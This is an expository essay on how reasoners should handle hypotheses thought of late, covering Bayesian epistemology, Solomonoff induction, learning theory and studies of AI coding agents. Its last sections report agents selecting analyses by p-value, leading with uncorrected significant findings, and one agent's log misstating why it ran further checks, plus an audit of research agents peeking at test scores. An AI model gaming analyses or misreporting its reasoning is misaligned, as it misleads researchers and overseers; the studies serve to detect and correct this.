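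The same people were much less consistent about the reserve. If someone has set aside 20 marbles for unseen colours and a new colour turns up, their estimates for that colour and for those still unseen should add up to about 20, apart from what they learn from the draw itself. When a fourth colour appeared, the total was more than twice what they had set aside. They took much of the credence for the new colour from the old colours instead of the reserve, as Earman thought scientists do in a revolution.

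These experiments tested reverse Bayesianism in a case where nobody disputes it. Balls from a second urn carry no information about the proportions in the first, so even Steele and Stefánsson would expect the ratio to stay the same. Becker and colleagues suggest next testing more complex surprises, which are harder to reconcile with existing beliefs.

### Starting again with the longest list

Fuchs, Tešić and Hahn (2024), in *Testing the Maximum Entropy Approach to Awareness Growth in Bayesian Epistemology and Decision Theory*, tested a surprise that does bear on an old hypothesis. They compared people's answers with a rule from objective Bayesianism, which is to choose the credences with the greatest entropy,

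H = −Σ P(ω) log P(ω)

where the sum covers every possibility ω. Entropy is greatest when all the possibilities are equally probable, so in practice one spreads credence as evenly as the known facts permit. When a new possibility comes to mind, one starts again with the longer list, as Strevens suggested. Someone who thinks of a possibility late will then end up with the same credences as someone who had it in mind from the start.

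In their example, Anne thinks there is a 15% chance that it rained overnight. The chance of the lawn being wet is 99% if it rained and 5% if it didn't. She finds the lawn wet, and her credence in rain rises to 78%. Then she learns that her neighbour has bought a sprinkler, which is very unlikely to have been on. Her credence in rain stays at 78%, because the 5% already covered every cause of a wet lawn other than rain. If the neighbour then says that the sprinkler was on, her credence in rain falls to 19%.

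Fuchs and colleagues gave stories like this to 237 people online, using phrases such as "very unlikely" instead of numbers. Some participants heard about both causes at the start, and others heard about the second only after judging the first. The timing made no significant difference to their answers, as the rule requires. A second experiment had 288 participants, but its published statistics for this comparison almost exactly repeat those of the first, apparently by mistake, so only the first experiment supports this result.

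Just hearing that the sprinkler existed also lowered people's confidence in rain, and the drop was significant in the second experiment. Under the maximum-entropy rule, it should have made little or no difference. People may have taken the mention of a sprinkler as a hint that it mattered, which would be reasonable because somebody wrote the story for them. The experiments are better evidence that people reconsider old explanations sensibly than that they maximise entropy, since any Bayesian with suitable priors would lose confidence in rain on learning that the sprinkler was on.

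The rule is attractive because it gives the inspector a prior, but that prior depends on how she words her list. If she lists three explanations and has no other information, dirty strips get a prior probability of one third. If she lists four combinations of kitchen and strip conditions, the probability is one half, and if she lists ten ways for a strip to become contaminated, it is higher still.

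### When the evidence prompted the idea

Going back to the beginning is good advice even for someone who rejects maximum entropy. The inspector calculated her credence of 0.9999997 in a careless kitchen from likelihoods that assumed the strips were accurate. If she now doubts that assumption because of the positives, she has reason to doubt the number, and scaling it down will not correct it.

A milder suspicion shows this best. Suppose it occurs to her not that all the strips are dirty but that each has a one-in-ten chance of turning positive on a safe dish. She has thought of no new condition of the kitchen. But a dish from a clean kitchen will now test positive with a probability of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1, or 0.109, and a dish from a careless one with a probability of 0.28. After five positives, the odds of "careless" over "clean" are

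(0.28 / 0.109)⁵ ≈ 112

instead of 3.2 million. Reverse Bayesianism would have her keep the second figure. If she applies the rule to her credences at the restaurant door, it does no harm, because doubts about strips are no reason to think a kitchen clean or careless. She can keep the even odds she started with, rewrite the likelihoods and conditionalize again. The "open-minded" agent in *Open-minded updatelessness* treats its commitments in much the same way, following the policy it now thinks it should have adopted at the outset.

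The question of when to rebuild is harder to settle. In the economic model of *Causal Persuasion* (2026), people who receive new data first try to extend their existing picture of what causes what, and revise it only if the data are incompatible with it. This is consistent with the idea of minimal change, but it would not have helped the inspector. Five positives were very improbable with a careless kitchen but still compatible with one, so she would never have had to question the strips.

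She also has to consider who gave her the idea. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) is about speakers who may raise a new possibility because it serves their interests. In its model, the listener must give the new possibilities some credence, but the ratios between her credences are preserved only among the cases she can't rule out given the speaker's motives. Suppose the restaurant's owner mentions dirty strips, and owners of careless kitchens are twice as likely to do so as owners of clean ones. The remark then doubles the odds of "careless" over "clean", whatever she decides about the strips.

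After finding one gap in her list, the inspector might expect others. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes an agent who repeatedly abandons her beliefs about causes after surprising observations, yet is certain each time that the truth is on her current list. In a variant of the model, the agent knows that the list may be incomplete but not what is missing. In Becker's second experiment, participants mostly lowered their estimate of unseen colours each time a new one appeared. That makes sense for an urn with a limited number of marbles, but an inspector who has just discovered that she forgot about the strips has no such reason to think her list is now complete.

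## Ideal machine reasoners that meet hypotheses late: models since 2011

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, described a reasoner that never has to add a hypothesis because it starts with every possible one. Its hypotheses are computer programs that could have produced the observations, and every program has a prior before the first observation arrives. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that the problem of new hypotheses is therefore "formally solved". Nobody can build such a reasoner, but several models of more limited reasoners start from its rule for priors or try to do without that rule.

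### A prior for every program

Solomonoff's universal prior for a hypothesis H is

P(H) = 2⁻ᴷ

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes what H predicts. Computer scientists call K the Kolmogorov complexity of H. Every extra bit halves the prior. One way to picture the rule is to imagine writing a program by tossing a coin for each bit, which would produce any particular ten-bit program once in 1,024 attempts. The code has to be one in which no program is the beginning of another, and this guarantees that the priors add up to no more than 1.

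Rathmanner and Hutter present the rule as a compromise between Epicurus, who recommended keeping every theory that fits the observations, and William of Ockham, who recommended keeping only the simplest. The universal prior gives some probability to every theory that a computer can work with, and more to simpler ones.

This approach is attractive for late hypotheses because the retroactive prior no longer depends on anyone's judgment. Whoever thinks of a new hypothesis gives it a prior of 2⁻ᴷ and conditionalizes on all the old evidence. K is the same even if that evidence prompted the idea.

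### A hypothesis that stores the data

Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times and writes down the results. The table compares three hypotheses about them, leaving out the few bits that every program needs for basic instructions.

| Hypothesis | Length | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 0 bits | 1 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| A program that stores the 100 results and prints them | 100 bits | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |
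| A rule that generates the same 100 results | 30 bits | 2⁻³⁰ | 1 | 2⁻³⁰ |

The program that stores the results has a likelihood 2¹⁰⁰ times as high as the fair coin's, but a prior lower by the same factor, so the two end up equally probable. Storing only part of the data doesn't help either. A program that stores twenty results and treats the other eighty as fair coin flips gains a factor of 2²⁰ in likelihood and loses the same factor in its prior. The 30-bit rule ends up 2⁷⁰ times as probable as any of these rivals, or about 10²¹ to 1.

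Demski imagines a rival of Einstein's called Dr. Bad, whose theory of gravity is a list of every observation astronomers have made of the planets. The list fits Mercury's orbit at least as well as general relativity does. If both theories had equal priors, Dr. Bad's would be at least as probable as Einstein's until new observations came in. A prior that favors shorter theories favors Einstein's even before then, because his equations are too short to contain a hidden table of orbits.

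The prior also corrects for searching through many programs. There are about a billion possible 30-bit programs and 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of results. Even someone who tried every 30-bit program would have at most a 2⁻⁷⁰ chance of finding one that reproduced a random sequence. A reader therefore doesn't need to know how many programs the inventor tried, which a Bonferroni correction would require.

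Rathmanner and Hutter's illustration is less convincing. They contrast Copernicus's elegant theory with an earth-centred one that astronomers had patched with epicycles, small circles whose centres move along larger ones. But Copernicus kept circular motion and used epicycles too, so his full theory may not take fewer bits to state.

### Eleven bits in the restaurant

The inspector's five positives favour dirty strips over a careless kitchen by 3,125 to 1, which is between 2¹¹ and 2¹². Under the universal prior, she should therefore blame the strips if that hypothesis takes at most eleven bits more to describe than the careless-kitchen hypothesis. Computers commonly use eight bits to store one letter, so making the description two letters longer could change her verdict.

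The length of a hypothesis also depends on the programming language it is written in. In a language with a short command for "contaminated", dirty strips would easily be the most probable explanation, but in one that had to spell out the chemistry they might not be. With enough data the choice of language stops mattering, because a program of fixed length can translate any such language into any other, and the two lengths of a hypothesis never differ by more than the length of that translator. This is the usual defence, but a translator can easily be thousands of bits long, and the inspector's evidence is worth fewer than twelve bits. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that for a short record of observations, one can always find a language that makes any chosen continuation the expected one.

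They hope that background knowledge will reduce the problem, and describe two ways to include it. One is to treat everything the reasoner has observed as part of the data, which makes the record long enough that the choice of language matters little. The other is to measure the length of a hypothesis given the background knowledge, so that programs can use that knowledge without becoming longer. The second way is more practical but creates a problem for late hypotheses. If the background knowledge includes the five positives, a program that merely copies them is very short. The inspector would have to remove them from her background knowledge first, which raises the same difficulty as Howson's reply to Glymour.

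K is also incomputable: no program can work it out for every hypothesis. Someone who writes a 30-bit program knows that K is at most 30, but generally can't prove that no shorter program would do. If a mathematician later found a 25-bit version, the prior would have been 32 times too low, though nobody had made a new observation. There are computable substitutes, such as a program's length plus the logarithm of its running time. Rathmanner and Hutter compare the ideal to perfect chess, which would require searching every line of play to the end. Chess programs only approximate this, but they are still useful.

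Martins (2017), in *Don't choose theories*, concludes that old evidence is a problem only for limited beings. Like Strevens's Bayesian, they should redo their earlier calculations with the new theory included, since the order in which people invent theories ought not to matter. Martins admits that this is usually impossible, and that nobody can estimate how far a calculation with a partial list of theories is from the correct one. For example, the catch-all hypothesis for Solomonoff's reasoner would consist of all the programs that nobody has examined yet. It would have a definite prior and a definite likelihood, but no one could compute either.

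Martins also points out that one theory corresponds to many programs, and that a single program can implement two theories with the same equations. The prior of a theory is then a sum over all its programs, which is even harder to find than the length of the shortest one. Martins nevertheless says that Solomonoff induction, unlike ordinary Bayesian reasoning, has no open problems about priors, but this overlooks the choice of programming language.

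Demski thinks that treating every hypothesis as if it had been there from the beginning can look like "dodging the question". A real thinker can consider only a limited number of hypotheses at a time, and adds and drops them as it goes. Demski asks whether there should be rules of rationality for doing that.

### A guarantee for rules chosen after seeing the data

Learning theory, a branch of computer science, studies how well a rule fitted to some examples will work on new ones. The Occam bound, one of its basic results, uses code lengths without treating them as credences, and it applies to someone who has examined only a few hypotheses.

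Suppose a researcher has n emails, each marked as spam or not, and looks for a rule that classifies all of them correctly. Before seeing the emails, she fixed a code that assigns each possible rule a length L, in bits, so that the values of 2⁻ᴸ for all the rules add up to at most 1. The emails are independent and come from the same source as the ones she will classify later.

Take a single rule that misclassifies more than a fraction ε of all emails from that source. The chance that it gets all n examples right is less than

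(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn)

Now let δ be the risk of error that the researcher will accept, and give each rule its own value of ε, with a more generous one for longer rules:

ε = (L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

Putting this into the previous line shows that a rule with an error rate above its ε has a chance of at most δ × 2⁻ᴸ of fitting all the examples. The chance that at least one such rule fits them all is at most the sum of the separate chances (the union bound), and this sum is at most δ because the values of 2⁻ᴸ add up to at most 1. So, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits all the examples has an error rate no higher than its ε. Because this covers all the rules at once, the researcher may study the emails as long as she likes before choosing a rule.

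With 1,000 emails and a 5% risk, a 30-bit rule that fits them all has an error rate of at most 2.4%. If she had named that one rule before seeing the emails, the limit would have been 0.3%, so choosing late raises it by about two percentage points. A rule that needs 1,000 bits because it stores the right answer for each email has a limit of about 70%, which is higher than the 50% error rate of a coin toss.

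The calculation is a Bonferroni correction with unequal shares. Each rule gets a share of 2⁻ᴸ, so the researcher doesn't have to count the rules she considered. This works only if she fixed the code before seeing the data. Otherwise, she could give her favourite rule a one-bit name and claim a meaningless limit of 0.4%.

The bound limits how often a rule will be wrong about more examples of the same kind, but it does not give a credence that the rule is true. It also doesn't help the inspector. With only five dishes, the limit is about 60% even for a rule she named before the meal. With a thousand dishes, it would support the rule that the strips always turn positive in this restaurant, but that rule would hold whether the strips were faulty or the kitchen infected everything. The boiled-water test could distinguish these explanations, but the bound doesn't cover it because it is not an example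 of the same kind.

### Forecasters who join late

Code length also doesn't help when the late arrival is a person. Demski's example is a website that scores people on their forecasts. If newcomers could claim points for old events, they would all say they would have predicted every one, and would overtake the users who had risked points at the time. Nobody can expose them by measuring the length of a person's description.

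Mourtada and Maillard (2017), in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, study this situation mathematically. An "expert" is any source of forecasts. In each round, an algorithm combines the experts' forecasts into a weighted average, then raises the weights of those who did well once the outcome is known. When the forecasts are probabilities and each expert's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the outcome, this is ordinary conditionalization, with each weight proportional to a prior times a likelihood.

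A newcomer has no likelihood for the rounds they missed. The algorithm fills the gap with the record of the weighted average itself:

newcomer's weight = starting weight × probability the average gave to all outcomes so far

In effect, it treats the newcomer as having agreed with everyone else until now.

Suppose the inspector applies this to "dirty strips", with equal starting weights for all three hypotheses. The average of "clean" and "careless" gave the five positives a probability of 0.00016, half of what "careless" gave them. "Dirty strips" therefore enters with a credence of one third, and "careless" falls to two thirds. With full credit for the five positives, "dirty strips" would have entered at 0.9997. Its credence still rises quickly with further positives, to 0.71 after a sixth and 0.93 after a seventh.

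The scheme is a strict form of predictivism, since a new hypothesis is credited only for what it predicts after it is added. It also satisfies reverse Bayesianism, because the old hypotheses' weights keep their ratios.

Mourtada and Maillard prove a guarantee about the rounds from the newcomer's entry onwards. With logarithmic loss, the total loss of the average over those rounds exceeds the newcomer's by at most

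ln(sum of all starting weights / newcomer's starting weight)

For the inspector, this is ln 3. If no more hypotheses are added, her combined forecast will have assigned the results at least a third of the probability that "dirty strips" assigned them, whatever the strips show next. This holds even if none of the experts is right and the outcomes follow no pattern.

The starting weights don't have to add up to 1, and the algorithm's user can choose each one when the expert arrives. Newcomers therefore can't use up a fixed reserve, as they could in Earman's picture, where new theories take their probability from a catch-all. But a milder form of that worry remains. If one new expert arrives every round for a million rounds and all get the same starting weight, the limit is 13.8 for each of them. If the weights are instead inversely proportional to the round of entry, the limit is about 9.6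 for an expert who joined in round 1,000 and 16.4 for one who joined in round 900,000. Mourtada and Maillard can calculate the limit for each choice of weights, but their mathematics doesn't show which newcomers deserve a higher weight.

This scheme ignores how well a new hypothesis fits past data. That is sensible when nobody can check what the hypothesis would have predicted beforehand, but it discards useful evidence when the hypothesis is a published theory. General relativity, for example, would have received no credit for Mercury's orbit, although anyone could see that the theory had no constant Einstein could have adjusted to fit it.

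### Patterns among mathematical facts

Demski doubts that code length always exposes cheating, even where it can be measured. Mathematicians often calculate a long stretch of a sequence, such as the prime numbers, and use it as evidence for a conjecture about the whole sequence. Someone might announce a new way to predict primes, using a program that turns out to contain one of the standard methods of calculating them. This is the same trick as Dr. Bad's, but the standard method is short, so the program has a high prior despite the trick.

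Solomonoff's reasoner isn't designed for this kind of uncertainty, because it already knows what every program will output. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), by five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in California, models a reasoner that lacks this knowledge. It describes the reasoner's credences as prices in a stock market. A share in a mathematical sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a credence of 0.5. While the shares trade, a theorem prover slowly publishes proofs.

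The traders in this market are programs that place orders based on past prices. They include every trading strategy that a computer can work out reasonably fast. The prices satisfy the "logical induction criterion" if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This weakens the usual betting argument, which requires unlimited knowledge of logic.

A trader doesn't need to understand the sentences. One might buy shares in both a sentence and its negation whenever the two together cost less than $1. Another might buy shares in "this digit of π is a seven" whenever they cost much less than 10 cents, because about a tenth of the digits are sevens. Such strategies would make unlimited profits unless the prices adjusted, so a reasoner who meets the criterion has to learn both patterns.

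Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can find suitable prices. They list all the strategies and combine them into one large trader, in which strategy k starts on day k with weight 2⁻ᵏ. Each day the algorithm searches for prices at which the large trader can gain very little, whatever turns out to be true. The permitted gain halves every day, so the trader's total gain stays below $1. If any single strategy could make unlimited profits, the large trader could too, so no strategy can.

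A strategy that starts on day 1,000 is much like a late-joining expert. It gets no profit from earlier days, however well it would have done, but it can use old data to decide what to bet on. If a certain program has output 0 for every even number checked so far, the strategy can buy shares in the claim that it will output 0 for the next one. If the strategy keeps winning, its wealth grows and the prices move towards its forecasts. Old facts thus affect the reasoner's credences through the new bets that strategies base on them. This is extremely slow, because a strategy with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ has to double its money roughly a thousand times before it has much influence.

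Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that their reasoner solves Glymour's problem only in "a weak sense", in that it keeps getting better at recognising patterns in data it has already seen. They think a strong solution would explain how to generate new scientific theories, whereas their algorithm finds its "theories" by "sheer brute force", working through the list of all strategies.

More broadly, the model's guarantees apply only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that someone could set every price to zero on the 23rd day without violating the criterion. The criterion therefore doesn't constrain how much credence to give a theory on the day somebody thinks of it, which is when the inspector needs to know.

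### Facts that a reasoner has always known

Demski also discusses a puzzle by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that makes it harder to imagine every hypothesis being present before any evidence arrives. Two reasoners want to know whether all numbers have a certain property. The weaker one checks some small numbers, finds that they have it, and becomes more confident about the rest. The stronger one can work out the small cases instantly, so it was certain of them from the start and they never raised its credence in the general claim. To become as confident as the weaker reasoner, it has to do the extra work of checking larger numbers.

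The stronger reasoner is apparently worse off for knowing more. It has always known the small cases, so it can't go back to a time before it knew them and count them as evidence. Mercury's orbit is different, because astronomers discovered it at some point.

*Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values* proposes measuring how much each fact supports a theory in a way that does not depend on the order in which the reasoner learned the facts. It uses the Shapley value, which averages an item's contribution over every possible order. In Eells's example of two pieces of evidence, E and F, learning E first raises the credence in a theory from 0.5 to 0.7, but learning E after F lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8. E's Shapley value is the average of 0.2 and −0.1, or 0.05. F's is 0.25, and the two add up to the total rise of 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.8.

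This calculation gives one answer, whereas Eells's own account gave two. The answer also differs from the result of Skyrms's comparison, in which E counted against the theory. But the calculation needs a credence for each combination of facts, including combinations that leave out something the reasoner has always known. For the stronger reasoner, we would have to say how confident it would be if it couldn't do simple sums.

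### Ideas that arrive after a commitment

A late hypothesis can also disrupt a plan. *Open-minded updatelessness* concerns AI systems that commit to a strategy before they have thought of everything relevant. Its proposal builds on "updateless" agents, which keep to the plan that looked best at the start even when later observations make another action look better. Such agents can do well in bargaining because others know they won't back down. But competition could push early AI systems to commit hastily, with important hypotheses missing from their priors.

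The main example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. For one driver, Alice, winning is worth 10, swerving 0 and a crash −90. She believes that the other driver can predict her perfectly and will act in his own interest. She therefore commits to driving on whatever he does, since she expects him to foresee this and swerve.

He drives on. Only then does it occur to her that some drivers never swerve for anyone. A "closed-minded" agent would ignore the thought and crash. An open-minded one asks what prior p it should have given to reckless drivers at the outset, and which plan would then have been best. On average, always driving on is worth

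10 × (1 − p) − 90 × p = 10 − 100p

and swerving when the other driver doesn't is worth 0. If Alice now thinks that p should have been 0.2, she swerves.

If she thinks it should have been 0.05, she drives on and crashes. This is odd because she can be certain that the other driver is reckless, since one who had predicted her would have swerved. An ordinary Bayesian would use that evidence and swerve in either case. Alice doesn't, because a reputation for never swerving gives her better results on average over all the drivers she might have met. Like the inspector, she chooses a retroactive prior after seeing the evidence that prompted the idea. But the inspector can correct a poor choice by testing another strip, and Alice can't correct hers because she has decided not to let what she sees change her plan.

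Being open-minded also makes her exploitable. Suppose she would settle on 0.2, and the other driver is not reckless but knows how she thinks. He can deliberately drive on so that the idea of reckless drivers occurs to her and she swerves. If the idea could not have occurred to her, he would have swerved and she would have won. *Open-minded updatelessness* shows that an agent can't always both follow the plan it currently judges best and be safe from people who, for their own benefit, make it aware of new possibilities. It defines a version of the agent for each aim and favors the one that follows the best plan, even though others can sometimes exploit it.

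Both versions need a method for setting priors whenever a new possibility comes up, which the proposal takes as given. It mentions the option of splitting the prior evenly between ordinary and reckless drivers, but describes this as unrealistic. It would be better to think about the processes that produce each kind of driver. Alice should swerve whenever p is above 0.1, so an even split would make her swerve before she had considered how common reckless drivers are.

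## AI agents that choose a hypothesis and test it on the same data: studies of 2025 and 2026

The guarantees of learning theory hold only for someone who fixed a code or a list of rules before seeing the data. Researchers now hand much of their data analysis to coding agents, which are large language models that can read files, write programs and run them. These agents usually choose a hypothesis after seeing the data. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 39% of economists, and 20% of quantitative social scientists overall, regularly used coding agents.

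### From a folder of data to a finding

A language model only produces text, one word or part of a word at a time. Engineers turn it into an agent by adding a program that looks for text naming an action, such as running a script. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the text so far, and has the model continue. This loop repeats until the model gives a final answer. An agent can therefore estimate an effect, read the p-value and decide what to try next.

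Gunsilius and colleagues followed this process using data from a classic 1994 study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger. The study compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, with restaurants in Pennsylvania, which had not. Gunsilius and colleagues gave the data on all 410 restaurants to GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model. They told the agent to compare the two states before and after the increase, but also asked it to explore several defensible analyses and lead with "the most statistically compelling finding". The agent still had to decide whether to count managers, how to treat part-time staff, and what to do about restaurants that had closed.

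It reported that the increase had raised employment by 2.97 workers per restaurant (p = 0.025). In their similar main analysis, Card and Krueger had estimated a gain of 2.30 workers (p = 0.055).

The agent then repeated the task about 3,000 times on random subsets of the restaurants. In 94% of these sessions it inspected the data within the first tenth of its steps, and in 98% it ran an analysis before writing any script. When a way of measuring employment or setting up the regression gave the lowest p-value, the agent was at least twice and up to 12.6 times as likely to choose it. Two stronger AI models rated 99.5% of the final analyses methodologically sound. A reader who checks such an analysis will usually find nothing wrong with it, because the problem is how the agent chose it.

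Human analysts also often choose a hypothesis and test it on the same data. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) partly blames statisticians, whose introductory textbooks encourage students to keep revising a model without warning them that this invalidates the usual p-values.

### Significant results where nothing had an effect

Nobody knows the true effect in the restaurant data, so Gunsilius and colleagues also created 100 datasets in which they knew it was zero. Each described an imaginary employment programme with 2,000 participants, half of whom had received its help. The programme had no effect on any of the nine outcomes, which included earnings, debt and psychological distress and were each measured after 6 and 12 months. In the prompt, the researchers told the agent that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study", and that it should explore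 the data as it saw fit. They also told it to explain its choice and discuss the exploratory nature of the finding.

The table shows what four agents reported. Its last three columns cover only the reports with a significant finding.

| Agent | Reports with a significant finding | Median number of tests the agent said it ran | Findings it corrected for multiple tests | Reports that opened with the corrected p-value |
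|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 58% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 100% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 100% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 96% | 10% |

When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the analyses that Luna chose on new datasets without effects, about 5% of the results were significant, the same rate as for a test chosen in advance. The individual tests were sound, and selection produced nearly all of Luna's significant findings.

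Gunsilius and colleagues also tested Luna on real data from three published studies. They either shuffled the records of who had received the treatment or invented a treatment that nobody had received. Luna reported a significant effect in 97% of 102 such datasets.

These figures come from agents asked for a compelling finding, so they don't apply to every use of an agent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 nearly always declined to lead with the most striking result in the restaurant data. In one session it wrote that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". But the same model reported a significant finding in 74% of the datasets without effects, so a reader can't infer from an agent's restraint on one task how it will behave on another.

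### Why the agents' own corrections fail

Most of the agents corrected for the number of tests they had run, but none of them returned the corrected p-value as their finding. 85% of Luna's reports of a significant result, and 31% of Sonnet's, began without giving any concrete reason to doubt it.

The corrected p-values further down were also wrong, because the agents counted only the tests they happened to run. A Bonferroni correction is valid only if the list of tests was fixed beforehand and includes every analysis the agent might have reported, whatever the data showed. With the full restaurant data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On subsets of the data, it counted anywhere from 6 to 194 tests and reported 129 different analyses in total. Correcting for even 38 tests would have raised the original p-value to 1. Sol's count of 26 was therefore too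 low for a valid correction, although the result was not significant even with that count.

Counting tests also penalises an agent for analyses that had no influence on its choice. An agent that would have reported the same analysis anyway should lose little by running other tests, like the paediatrician who had good reasons to expect link 13. Gunsilius and colleagues looked at 49 datasets with a real effect in which Sol reported the same analysis each time. Of the findings, 30 were still significant after Sol's own corrections, and 39 were after a correction for how strongly its choice depended on the result.

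### Running the agent again

Correcting for a hypothesis that was chosen and tested on the same data requires knowing what the analyst would have reported if the data had come out differently. Nobody can find this out about a person, because a person can't forget the original data and start again. An agent's model keeps no memory between sessions, so researchers can give it the same prompt with different data and see which hypothesis it chooses.

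Gunsilius and colleagues use such reruns to estimate a "selection multiplier", λ. It measures how much more often the agent picks an analysis when the result looks good:

λ = P(agent picks the analysis, given a p-value this low or lower) / P(agent picks the analysis)

corrected p-value = reported p-value × λ

In the paper's small example, an agent chooses between two analyses, and the effect that the first one tests does not exist. The p-value of the first analysis is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the p-value is p, the agent reports the first analysis with probability 1 − p and otherwise reports the second. It reports the first analysis half the time overall, but with an average probability of 0.975 when the p-value is 0.05 or lower. The multiplier is 0.975 / 0.5, or 1.95, so a reported p-value of 0.05 becomes 0.0975.

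The correction applies Bayes' theorem. If there is no effect, the probability of a p-value of 0.05 or lower is 0.05. Multiplying by λ gives the probability of such a p-value among the datasets on which the agent picks this analysis, which are the only datasets for which readers see the p-value. The method builds on earlier work by Anav Sood. According to *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026), Sood's method needs only the p-values, whereas most methods of selective inference need the full data. But Sood's method assumes a known selection rule, and nobody can write down the rule an agent follows.

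Gunsilius and colleagues therefore estimate the two probabilities. They save the program for the agent's chosen analysis and run it on many random subsets of the data. They sort the subsets by whether the result is at least as low as the original p-value. Then they reset the agent and let it analyse subsets of both kinds from the beginning.

They applied this to a survey of 154,921 people in 46 countries, which many research teams had already used to study whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. The prompt was written as if by a researcher whose team worked with groups favouring more open immigration. Luna ran the same regression for six questions about welfare. All six estimates were negative, and it chose support for the unemployed because that had "the clearest negative estimate". Support was 4.6 points lower on a 100-point scale where the share of immigrants was 10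 percentage points higher (p = 0.0123).

On subsets of 16 countries, Luna picked this analysis again in 79 of 500 sessions when its p-value was 0.0123 or lower, and in 32 of 500 when it was higher. These are rates of 0.158 and 0.064. Without a real association, the p-value would be that low in 1.23% of datasets, so

P(agent picks the analysis) = 0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064 ≈ 0.0652

λ = 0.158 / 0.0652 ≈ 2.42

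corrected p-value = 0.0123 × 2.42 ≈ 0.030

The finding was still significant. But Luna had written in its log that it went on to the other questions as a "breadth check" and not because of the first result. The reruns show that the first result did affect that choice, so anyone relying on the log would have been misled.

For the restaurant data, Luna's multiplier was 1.72, which raised the p-value from 0.025 to 0.043. Because the number of reruns was limited, the corrected value could be as high as 0.052, so the finding no longer passed the test. Sonnet's multiplier was 1.00. It picked the same analysis about 90% of the time whether or not the result looked good, so its p-value needed no correction for the thirty or so times it looked at the data.

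However, a multiplier of 1 rules out selection only in the agent's own session. Sonnet mentioned Card and Krueger in 19% of its sessions, and if it chose the analysis because it remembered their paper, the correction would miss any search the two economists made in 1994. Memory of the paper probably wasn't the main reason for its choice, since the multiplier was still 1.01 after Gunsilius and colleagues disguised the data.

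Reruns also show that findings about agents can go out of date quickly. An earlier study reported that agents playing opponents or supporters of immigration tended to produce results that suited their side. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced this with the model from that study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the effect disappeared with Sonnet 5.5 and Luna. Researchers estimate the multiplier afresh for each finding, so it doesn't depend on a general theory of how agents behave.

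### How well the correction works

The table shows how often Luna's findings were significant before and after the correction. A finding passes the corrected test only if the upper limit for its corrected p-value is below 0.05.

| Data | Luna's own p-value | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated programme with no effect | 98% | 5.1% |
| Real studies with a shuffled or invented treatment | 97% | 5.9% |
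| Programme that raises employment by 6.2 percentage points | 100% | 49.5% |
| Programme that raises employment by 9.6 percentage points | 100% | 87.9% |

Luna reports a significant finding almost as often when the programme does nothing as when it works, so such a report should raise a reader's credence that the programme works only from 0.5 to about 0.505. A finding that passes the corrected test is fairly good evidence. It is about ten times as likely if the programme has the smaller real effect as if it has none, so it should raise the credence from 0.5 to about 0.91. But the corrected test misses the smaller effect half the time, while a test of employment named in advance would have missed it only a fifth of the time.

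The correction also assumes that the prompt is independent of the data. If a researcher tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the best result, rerunning the agent does not account for that choice. The agent has to describe its analysis accurately and recognise when two analyses are the same, though a stronger model can check this. The units of data, here restaurants or countries, have to be independent, which excludes most time series.

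The least secure assumption is that the agent favors good-looking results about as strongly on the subsets as on the full data. A pattern visible in 2,000 people may disappear in 200. If such a pattern led the agent to its hypothesis, the reruns could underestimate how much the agent's selection affected the result, and more reruns on subsets of the same size would not correct this.

The method also requires the agent to pick the same analysis again fairly often. Gunsilius and colleagues had 99 usable simulated datasets without effects, and in 19 of them the agent never repeated its choice, so they could not estimate a multiplier. A prompt such as "find me something interesting" makes this failure more likely. The method therefore suits agents that choose among familiar options better than agents that come up with unusual ideas.

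If the agent picks a hypothesis only when the result is at least as striking as the one it saw, the corrected p-value is 1. The inspector would be in this position if fewer than five positives could not have made her suspect the strips. The correction takes her suspicion as given, and so discards the evidence that prompted it. *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* describes the same loss in general terms, warning that a choice that uses all the information may leave little for the test. The correction is a sensible way to limit false alarms, but the positives can still be evidence for dirty strips, because it doesn't change how probable they are under each hypothesis.

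### What the logs show and the papers leave out

Rerunning an agent requires the same model, and companies regularly retire their models. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, audited two systems that carry out whole machine-learning projects and write the papers. They had to replace one system's code-writing model because its maker had stopped supporting it. After a model is retired, the session log may be the only evidence of how the agent searched.

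Machine-learning researchers normally fit a model to training data, compare versions on validation data, and use a separate test set once, at the end, to measure the chosen version's performance. Luo and colleagues tested whether Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 used test scores to choose what to report. From each project's logs, they took five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on all three kinds of data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and had each system choose again. If the systems had ignored test scores, the reversal would not have changed their choices.

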